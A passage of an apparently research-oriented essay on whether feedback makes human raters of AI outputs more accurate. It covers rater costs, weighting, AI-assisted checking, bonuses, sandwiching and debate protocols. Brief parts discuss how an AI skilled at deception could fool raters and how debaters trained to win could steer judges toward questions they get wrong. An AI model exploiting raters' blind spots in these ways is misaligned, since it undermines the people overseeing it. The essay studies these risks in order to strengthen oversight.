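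The simplest remedy is to leave questions of taste out of the scored items. When raters must apply a developer's policy, the developer could ask them both whether a reply breaks the policy and whether they personally object to the reply, then give feedback only on the first answer. Raters could then learn the policy without having to hide their objections, and the developer would still find out how many of them object.

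### Thinking about oneself instead of the task

Feedback can also make people perform worse even when the answers are right and the items are well chosen. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 comparisons, covering 23,663 observations, from research on many kinds of task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons.

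Chance would produce some of those falls even if feedback always helped. The average comparison had about 39 observations. If they came from two equal groups and the true effect were always 0.41, roughly 10% of comparisons would show a fall. That is far less than a third, which fits Kluger and DeNisi's finding that sampling error can't explain the result. They also couldn't explain it by whether people heard about their successes or their failures.

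Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback changes what people pay attention to. In their 1998 article, *Feedback Interventions*, they explain that people have limited attention, so those who are thinking about themselves have less left for the task, and their emotions may interfere too. Consistent with this, feedback that included praise or harsh criticism helped less than feedback that didn't direct attention to the person. Feedback also worked better on simple or familiar tasks than on complex or unfamiliar ones, though they say they have no theory that predicts which tasks will benefit.

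If the same is true of rating, leaderboards are riskier than marking raters' answers, especially for hard judgements. A rater who has just dropped from third place to ninth may spend the next few items thinking about their rank. The apparent losses among people who had underrated themselves on logic questions might be another example, although luck could explain them.

Kluger and DeNisi recommend giving feedback only alongside clear goals, which keeps attention on the task. Telling a rater "you missed six of the last ten harmful replies, and the goal is to miss no more than two" gives them something specific to work on, unlike "you are in the bottom quarter of raters". They also advise organisations to test feedback before relying on it. A developer could show a leaderboard to a random half of its raters, give everyone the same marked answers, and compare the two groups' accuracy on hidden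 items. If the leaderboard group does worse on the hard items, the developer should remove the leaderboard and keep the marked answers.

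## What does feedback cost, and what else would the money buy?

Feedback takes up raters' and experts' time, which costs money that a developer could spend on more raters. If many raters share the same scored items, feedback can pay for itself by making each rater two to four percentage points more accurate, but with a small group the gain must be much larger. Among the alternatives, weighting raters by their past accuracy and calibration and using people only where an AI is unsure have both raised accuracy in large experiments, while bonuses for accuracy have achieved little.

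### What scored items cost

Before raters can get feedback on their accuracy, someone has to work out the correct answers. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, five experts judged each of 20 items for every task and language and explained their scores in writing, so each 20-item test took 100 expert judgements.

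*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cheaper method for comparisons of chatbot replies. Experts check only the comparisons for which a reward model's confidence is highest. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence. These comparisons are good for catching careless raters, but they are probably too easy to teach careful ones much.

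Scored items also take up raters' time, and researchers who evaluate AI-written text already use a lot of that time for checks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) used 12 checks for every 100 segments of text. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), about 20 of every 100 items were checks. The share was a third in Epping and colleagues' study and 9 in 20 in *QAScore* (2022), a study of computer-generated questions.

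Many of these checks are repeated items or deliberately damaged copies, which cost almost nothing to make. They show whether a rater is consistent and paying attention. But feedback on them would mostly teach raters to spot that kind of damage, so a developer who wants to improve raters' judgement still needs items with expert answers.

Waiting for those answers delays feedback. If a developer replaces its model every two months and experts need two weeks to prepare new items, raters work without up-to-date feedback about a quarter of the time. Once the answers exist, software can mark raters' work immediately.

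Showing raters the answers also uses up the scored items, because an item can't test a rater who has already seen its answer. In *SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, the labelling platform never gave a rater the same scored item twice, which limited how much each person could do. If a project had 200 scored items and one in every five items was scored, a rater would run out after 1,000 items, or one 40-hour week at 25 items an hour.

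A developer can use fewer scored items by placing most of them early. In an Amazon study, *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help*, people drew boxes around faces in images. One group got feedback on images 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then on one image in 20. Over 100 images, this schedule uses 11 scored items, compared with 20 if every fifth image is scored. Quality was about the same under both schedules and held steady as people continued. When people got feedback only at the start, quality declined later.

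### How many items a track record needs

In the earlier example, a rater's score on 20 items varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 points. The table shows how the margin narrows with more items for a rater who is right 70% of the time, and how much work it takes to collect the scores.

| Scored items | Margin of error | Total items, if one in five is scored | Hours, at 25 items an hour |
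|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 100 | 4 |
| 100 | 9 points | 500 | 20 |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 2,000 | 80 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Measuring improvement is harder because the scores before and after feedback are both uncertain. With 400 items scored each time, the margin of error on the change is more than six percentage points, so a developer could easily miss a real gain of five.

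A rater can learn from the first correction, so outcome feedback doesn't need this much precision. The long track record is necessary only for judging individual raters, for example to decide whom to pay more.

### Feedback or more raters?

Suppose a developer wants labels for 300 chatbot replies and can pay for 1,500 judgements, enough for five raters to judge each reply. If two in five judgements went to scored items instead, that would use 600 and leave 900, or three per reply.

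If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. For three raters with feedback to match five without it, feedback must raise each rater's accuracy to about 74.4%.

Feedback has less cost to offset when fewer items are scored. In the last two rows of this table, some replies get five ratings and the others get three.

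| Share of items scored | Average ratings per reply | Accuracy each rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 70% |
| 40% | 3 | 74.4% |
| 20% | 4 | 72.1% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 71.0% |

In the detection trials, feedback raised accuracy by about ten points among the Czech readers but not at all among the people judging freelancers' profiles. Spending on feedback could therefore be much better or much worse than spending on extra raters, depending on whether the raters have a mistaken belief that feedback can correct.

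The table leaves out the cost of the experts. Suppose 20 raters do this work, each judging 30 scored items and 45 replies. If five experts judge every scored item and an expert's judgement costs four times as much as a rater's, the experts' work costs as much as 600 ordinary judgements. For the same total, the developer could have bought seven ratings per reply. A majority of seven raters is right 87% of the time, so feedback would have to raise each rater's accuracy from 70% to about 78% to match that.

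With 200 raters and ten times as many replies, the same 30 items would cost the equivalent of 0.2 ratings per reply. Feedback is therefore cheapest per reply for large groups doing the same task. It is also cheap for a developer who already uses expert-marked items to check raters, because the developer pays extra only for the time raters spend reading their results and for replacing the items they have seen.

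Extra raters can be cheaper too if the developer doesn't ask all of them about every reply. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) argues that an efficient labelling system has to allow for some items being harder than others. A simple way to do this is to stop once three of a possible five raters agree. The result is always the same as a full vote of five, but if raters are right 70% of the time, the developer needs only 3.9 judgements per reply on average. The same method cuts the number of judgements from three raters with feedback to about 2.4, so the comparison between extra raters and feedback doesn't change much.

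### When raters share errors

These calculations all assume independent errors, which makes additional raters look better than they are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time.

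Extra raters help less when raters tend to make the same errors. Suppose a fifth of the 300 replies are misleading, and each rater judges 30% of those and 80% of the rest correctly, so overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority of three is now right 76% of the time and a majority of five 79%. The two extra raters add less than three points, compared with more than five when errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of raters would reach only 80%, because the majority would be wrong on every misleading reply.

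If feedback raised raters' accuracy on the misleading replies from 30% to 40%, three raters with feedback would do as well as five without it. If it raised that accuracy to 60%, three raters would reach 85% overall, which no number of raters without feedback could achieve.

Feedback has its greatest advantage over more raters on misleading replies, so the developer needs scored items that resemble them. These are the hardest items to make, because ordinary raters get them wrong and a reward model trained on those raters' preferences may too. A developer who saves money by choosing only clear-cut items will miss these cases.

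### Weighting raters by their record

A developer can also use scored items to decide how much each rater's answer should count. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues tested this in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (2025). They had 376 people estimate the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true.

The researchers combined the answers in several ways. In one, they averaged the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which gives near-certain answers more influence. In another, they first recalibrated each person's answers using 600 claims whose truth or falsehood was known. If someone's answers were unrelated to the truth, recalibration moved them all to 50%, so that person no longer affected the result.

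| How the answers were combined | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 1 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | Nearly 70% |
| Average of probabilities | 10 | 73% |
| Average of log-odds | 50 or more | 77% |
| Average of log-odds, each person recalibrated | 50 or more | 82% |
| Statistical model of each person, no known answers | 50 or more | 83% |

Asking raters for probabilities and averaging them costs almost nothing extra and was more accurate than counting their votes. Applying one recalibration formula to the whole group didn't improve accuracy, so the five-point gain from recalibration came from correcting raters differently. The largest figures require 50 ratings per claim, far more than most developers can afford, but recalibration helped even with three.

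The last method in the table alternates between estimating which claims are true and estimating how each person tends to answer. It needs many answers from each person, and its estimates could be wrong if most people share the same false belief.

Stinson and colleagues also tested feedback in the same experiment, randomly assigning people to seven conditions. One group never saw the correct answers, another saw them after each block of claims, and the rest saw them after every claim, in some cases with other people's results or imaginary coins as a reward. They found no significant effect on people's accuracy, confidence or Brier scores.

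With about 54 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But the result is still disappointing given how many corrections people received. Feedback probably did little because facts, unlike style, mostly don't repeat from one item to the next.

Weighting can work with far fewer than 600 scored items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best number for raters who estimate quantities such as prices, when each rater is consistently too high or too low by some unknown amount. If every real item gets $r$ ratings, each rater answers $k$ scored items, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a rater's random error, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

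$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

More scored items reduce the second factor, but they leave fewer ratings for the real work, so $r$ falls. For a rater who answers $\ell$ items in total, the best number of scored items, $k$, is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$, such as 9 out of 100 or 49 out of 2,500. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the best numbers rise to about 15 and 84.

So for long jobs, weighting requires scoring only 2 or 3% of the items. If a project scores 20%, the extra scoring is worth the money only if it has some other benefit, such as teaching raters or deterring careless work.

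Developers can also use scores to drop raters. In a simulation with 31 raters and ten scored items, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) found that fewer than ten well-chosen raters beat a larger group that used the whole budget. But the simulation was unusually favourable to selection because the raters' accuracies varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

### Letting an AI do the easy part

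Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of people.

However, people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

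This arrangement also saves rater time. Collecting five ratings for each of the 280 uncertain sentences takes 1,400 judgements, compared with 9,590 for all 1,918 sentences. The developer could spend some of the savings on feedback about difficult cases. But making people's verdicts ten points more accurate would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, because they judge only 15% of the sentences.

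The researchers also tried nine ways of having the AI help people with the uncertain sentences. Only showing search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, led to significantly higher accuracy than no help (73.3% versus 67.3%). In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes from raters who had this help gave 91.3% accuracy overall. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

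In a later round, the same pool of raters was right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence no longer made a significant difference. On the uncertain sentences, showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice and don't describe telling raters which verdicts were wrong. If they are right, keeping experienced raters may be worth more than some kinds of AI help. But the rise may have come from weaker raters leaving, and other studies have found that practice alone does little.

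AI assistance doesn't always save time either. In the fact-checking experiments, every form of AI help made people slower. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by contrast, people who started from errors marked by an AI took 52 seconds per segment instead of 58. That 10% saving would nearly offset the time needed for the study's 12 checks per 100 segments.

### Paying for accuracy

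Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a bonus on 2,784 people. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided, for each table, whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted was correct. The researchers randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn an extra £0.75.

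The bonus did not improve accuracy. It was small, averaging 7.5 pence per person on top of £1.95 in basic pay, and people may have doubted that they could reach the top tenth. But larger bonuses have also had disappointing results. Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, and accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

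The Amazon experiment directly compared feedback with changes in pay. Its quality score, out of 100, measured how closely people's boxes matched the correct ones. People with ordinary pay scored 73.7, and those who also got feedback on every fifth image scored 75.5. Paying in proportion to the number of faces in each image lowered the score to 69.1. Low basic pay with a bonus for every correct box lowered it to 59.5, perhaps because people didn't trust the promise of a bonus.

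Adding a bonus to feedback didn't help in that experiment either. People who got a bonus for good results on the scored images scored 74.7, and those who got a warning after poor results scored 75.5, not a significant difference. The best version, which scored 79.3, combined feedback with a running display of each person's accuracy, bonuses at two levels, and the removal of people who kept failing. Part of its gain may have come from driving out weak raters rather than from better feedback.

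Bonuses also depend on accurate scores. Suppose a developer pays a bonus to every rater who gets at least 75% of the scored items right. With 20 items, 42% of raters whose true accuracy is 70% will earn it by luck, and 20% of raters whose true accuracy is 80% will miss it. With 100 items, those shares fall to 16% and 9%.

Even that may overstate the benefit of more scored items, because a rater who is almost certain to earn the bonus can ease off until they only just qualify. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that, as a result, the developer's loss from being unable to directly observe raters' effort shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of scored items. Going from 25 items to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4. They recommend scoring between a few tens and a hundred items.

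Paying raters more also can't make up for knowledge they lack. In the emissions task, people caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a correct figure, even though the rules were on every screen. People who had misunderstood the rules could have tried harder for a bonus and still made the same mistake. A correction with an explanation might have shown them what they had got wrong.

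## What can serve as feedback when nobody knows the right answer?

Feedback on accuracy requires known answers, but oversight matters most on questions where nobody has them. Developers could instead use experts' answers, outcomes that become known later, agreement among raters or another AI's verdict. Each can teach raters something useful but can also mark a wrong judgment as correct. No published trial appears to have tested whether raters who improve with feedback on checkable questions also do better on harder questions where they get no feedback.

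### Questions that experts can answer

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed *sandwiching*, which means choosing a task at which an AI is better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the AI, and the more capable group provides the standard for judging the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would check it.

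A developer could turn the doctors' verdicts into scored questions. Raters would decide whether a piece of advice was sound, then see what the doctors thought and why. This would give them practice at judging an AI that knows more than they do. But they might learn only that the AI is usually right, or pick up some medical knowledge that wouldn't help them judge an AI on other subjects.

In Cotra's design, the experts don't help train the AI, because the exercise is practice for a time when AI surpasses everyone, leaving no experts to ask. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) follows this rule in software design. A user with little development expertise guides a model as it drafts a product's requirements, and an expert who wasn't involved in the drafting evaluates the result.

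Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, relaxed the rule in an early sandwiching experiment. Participants each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. One group answered specialist exam questions, and the other answered questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed per question. With the chatbot, people were right 75% of the time on the exams and 77% on the stories, about ten percentage points better than the chatbot alone. These figures cover eight people and exclude two who did very well without help.

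Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could tell which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. They learned some techniques, such as trusting its facts but not its arithmetic, but their accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. With about 400 answers in each half, the margin of error is about six points. There was also no comparison group without feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the corrections helped.

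Bowman and colleagues point out that the corrections also removed one of the main difficulties of oversight. Without an answer key, people have to work out for themselves when their method is reliable enough to use. The researchers planned to have later participants practise on a different task instead.

Feedback in such an experiment may also teach people to defer to the AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent the chatbot fewer messages on the exam questions they got right than on those they got wrong. The paper suggests that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and followed the chatbot when they didn't. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and follows a chatbot that is right on 60% of the rest will be right 76% of the time without noticing any of its mistakes. This strategy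 stops helping once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can. The evidence that people used it is indirect, because they may have asked more about questions they found hard. The pattern also did not appear for the stories.

Sometimes no single expert knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks on which a specialist can only rule an answer out. A heart specialist, for example, might be sure that a patient's problem isn't in the heart without knowing what it is. Even this is enough to estimate a rater's accuracy. Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, the specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random, and the rater chooses the ruled-out answer on a share $q$ of questions. Each of the rater's mistakes has a $1/(K-1)$ chance of being the answer ruled out, so

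$$\text{accuracy}=1-(K-1)\,q$$

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and one has been ruled out that is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. A rater who picks the ruled-out answer 10% of the time is then right about 70% of the time. Estimating the rater's accuracy equally precisely from known right answers would take only about a quarter as many questions. Ruled-out answers are even less useful as feedback, because the rater would learn of only about a third of their mistakes.

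### Answers that arrive later

Some questions can be answered later, such as whether a forecast comes true or whether code works once people use it. If a developer recorded raters' verdicts and graded them once the outcome was known, raters would learn from what happened rather than from someone's opinion.

If raters have to wait for the right answer to become known, the developer may have replaced the model by then, or the mistake may already have done the harm that oversight was meant to prevent. Questions that resolve quickly may also differ from those that matter most. For example, practice at predicting next month's results may not help someone judge whether a safety plan will work for ten years.

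Outcomes can also make raters look more accurate than they are, because some outcomes are never observed. Suppose a rater reviews 100 code changes, of which 20 are faulty, and approves 70, including 5 of the faulty ones. The 30 rejected changes include 15 that were sound, so the rater was right 80% of the time. But only the approved changes go into use, and 65 of those 70 work, so the rater appears to be right 93% of the time and never learns about the 15 needless rejections. A developer could correct this by testing a random sample of the rejected changes in a safe test environment.

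### Agreement with other raters

Suppose a chatbot says that goldfish have a three-second memory, which is a common myth, and eight out of ten raters mark the reply as correct. If the software treats the majority's verdict as the answer, it will mark the two raters who were right as wrong. They may then rate the next popular myth they see as correct.

Comparing raters still catches careless mistakes, but even a very confident group can be wrong. Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of the four people on each task, giving more weight to confident ones. When the group's confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. All four people had used the same chatbot, so it could have misled them in the same way.

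A developer can also check whether raters are consistent. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses an experiment in which employers received CVs that were identical except for names that sounded either white or African American, and the name affected whether they replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Showing raters two versions of an AI's output that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter would expose some biases without an answer key, though it would miss errors that a rater makes on both versions.

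### Another AI's verdict

An AI can give a verdict on every item immediately and cheaply. People can learn from an AI, as the blood-cell novices did when they picked up its caution. But an AI used as a marker may share the blind spots of the AI that raters are judging, particularly if both learned from similar text.

Feedback from a second AI can make a rater more accurate overall but worse at catching errors. Suppose a model gets 20% of hard questions wrong. A second AI accepts 95% of the model's right answers but catches only half of its wrong ones, so its verdicts are 86% accurate. A human rater accepts 80% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones, so the rater's verdicts are 76% accurate. If feedback teaches the rater to match the second AI, the rater's accuracy will rise by ten points, but the rater will miss 50% of the model's errors instead of 40%. As with any answer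 key, experts would need to check a sample of the second AI's verdicts, including plenty of approvals.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged an AI's answers after being told that it was right most of the time, but not always. The two-choice questions covered surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban, and the AI answered 75% of them correctly. The published instructions include no step in which participants saw the correct answers, so the experiments show how people judge without feedback.

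In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. Neither group beat the AI alone. People who read both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but that analysis was exploratory.

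People were right in 72 conversations about questions that the AI had answered wrongly. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. Feedback might encourage more people to look for contradictions, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably fail against an AI that was skilled at deception or whose false beliefs were consistent.

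In the second experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each. They stated a probability, read the AI's answer, revised their probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final probability. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI output were also right 73% of the time.

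On average, research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. In a shorter 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues quote a participant who decided the AI must be right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". GPT-4's research questions were not much help in finding such information. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

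A rater who searches for problems in an answer and finds none can reasonably trust it slightly more. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A rater who finds no problems should then be 81% sure that the AI is right. But because some searches do expose errors, a rater's average confidence in the AI's wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose.

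Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias among people who believed the AI was probably right and then took anything that supported its answer as confirmation. Some participants may also have trusted the AI too little at first and come to trust it more during their research.

Feedback on easy questions could make this kind of error worse. If research exposes 90% of wrong answers to easy questions, an answer is right 97% of the time when a search finds nothing wrong with it. Raters would learn from their results that such an answer is almost certainly right, but on the hard questions it is right only 81% of the time. To correct this overconfidence, the scored items would have to include wrong answers whose flaws a quick search usually misses, and only experts could identify those.

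### Designing for raters who make mistakes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats errors like these mainly as a design problem. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, assumes that an output's quality is knowable in theory, even if raters can't see it. UK AISI asks how to combine flawed human judgements into a training signal that still rewards good outputs. Its suggestions include giving confident judgements more weight, pooling several raters' answers, and letting raters discuss an item before they judge it. It also asks whether raters tend to ignore AI assistants' advice or follow it too readily.

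The agenda's eight questions about raters don't include whether telling them when they were wrong would make them more accurate. The closest is whether people can learn how much time to spend on each judgement. But some of the agenda's suggestions still require known answers. For example, a developer who wants to give less weight to poorly calibrated raters needs known answers to identify them.

Another approach is to accept that judges will sometimes be wrong and design a debate that tolerates it. Theorists have sketched a version that assumes judges are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, drawn from some distribution $\mu$, without assuming which ones. An AI called Alice defends a statement and another called Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a rule $R$ that marks some questions, and he can replace the human answers to those questions with whatever he likes, as long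 as he doesn't mark too many:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[R(x)=1\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when some argument for her statement would survive any set of human errors of that size. An argument that depends on one doubtful judgement will fail, because Bob can overwrite that judgement.

This protocol may also reject true statements, because the judgements that bear on one obscure question might make up less than $\varepsilon$ of all questions, which would let Bob overwrite all of them.

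It is also unclear which questions $\mu$ should represent. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win could steer the judges towards strange questions in that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that come up in debates would avoid this problem, but a low error rate on ordinary questions would then not be very reassuring.

Estimating $\varepsilon$ still requires answers to check the judges against. On some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time could produce better answers than the judges, and a developer could count how often the judges disagreed with the team. Those answers could also serve as feedback for the judges. If feedback halved the judges' error rate, Bob could overwrite only half as many answers, so Alice could successfully defend more true statements. The developer would need a new set of questions to confirm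 the lower rate.

### A test of transfer

To test whether feedback on checkable questions helps judges with harder ones, researchers can withhold answers they already know. They could adapt the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Judges would first practise on fairly easy questions from two of the four subjects. A random half of the judges would see the correct answer each time, the evidence for it, and a tally of how often they were right at each level of confidence. The other half would judge the same questions without feedback.

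Everyone would then judge harder questions without feedback, some from the subjects they had practised and some from the other two. Two of the criteria for debate questions in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* would also apply: the wrong answers must be plausible, and judges must be able to check some of the relevant facts.

A judge who always accepted the AI's answer would be right 75% of the time, so the researchers should report separately how many of the AI's wrong answers judges catch and how many of its right answers they reject. They should also check whether judges still become too confident after fruitless research. If feedback helped only in the subjects judges practised, the judges probably learned some law or surgery rather than a better way to check an AI.

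Each group would need to judge about 350 wrong answers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share caught. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, that means 1,400 judgements per group, which would take about 470 hours at 20 minutes each and cost about $25,000 at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues initially paid. Comparing the groups separately on familiar and unfamiliar subjects would double these figures. Using questions the AI gets wrong half the time would halve the number of judgements, but it might make judges more suspicious than they would be of a real system.

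No experiment can include questions that nobody can answer. Cotra argues that if the same methods work in several fields and for people of different abilities, there is no particular reason to expect them to fail when an AI goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Researchers would therefore learn more by repeating the test at several levels of difficulty. If the benefit of feedback shrank steadily as the questions got harder, developers would have little reason to count on it for questions that experts can't answer.
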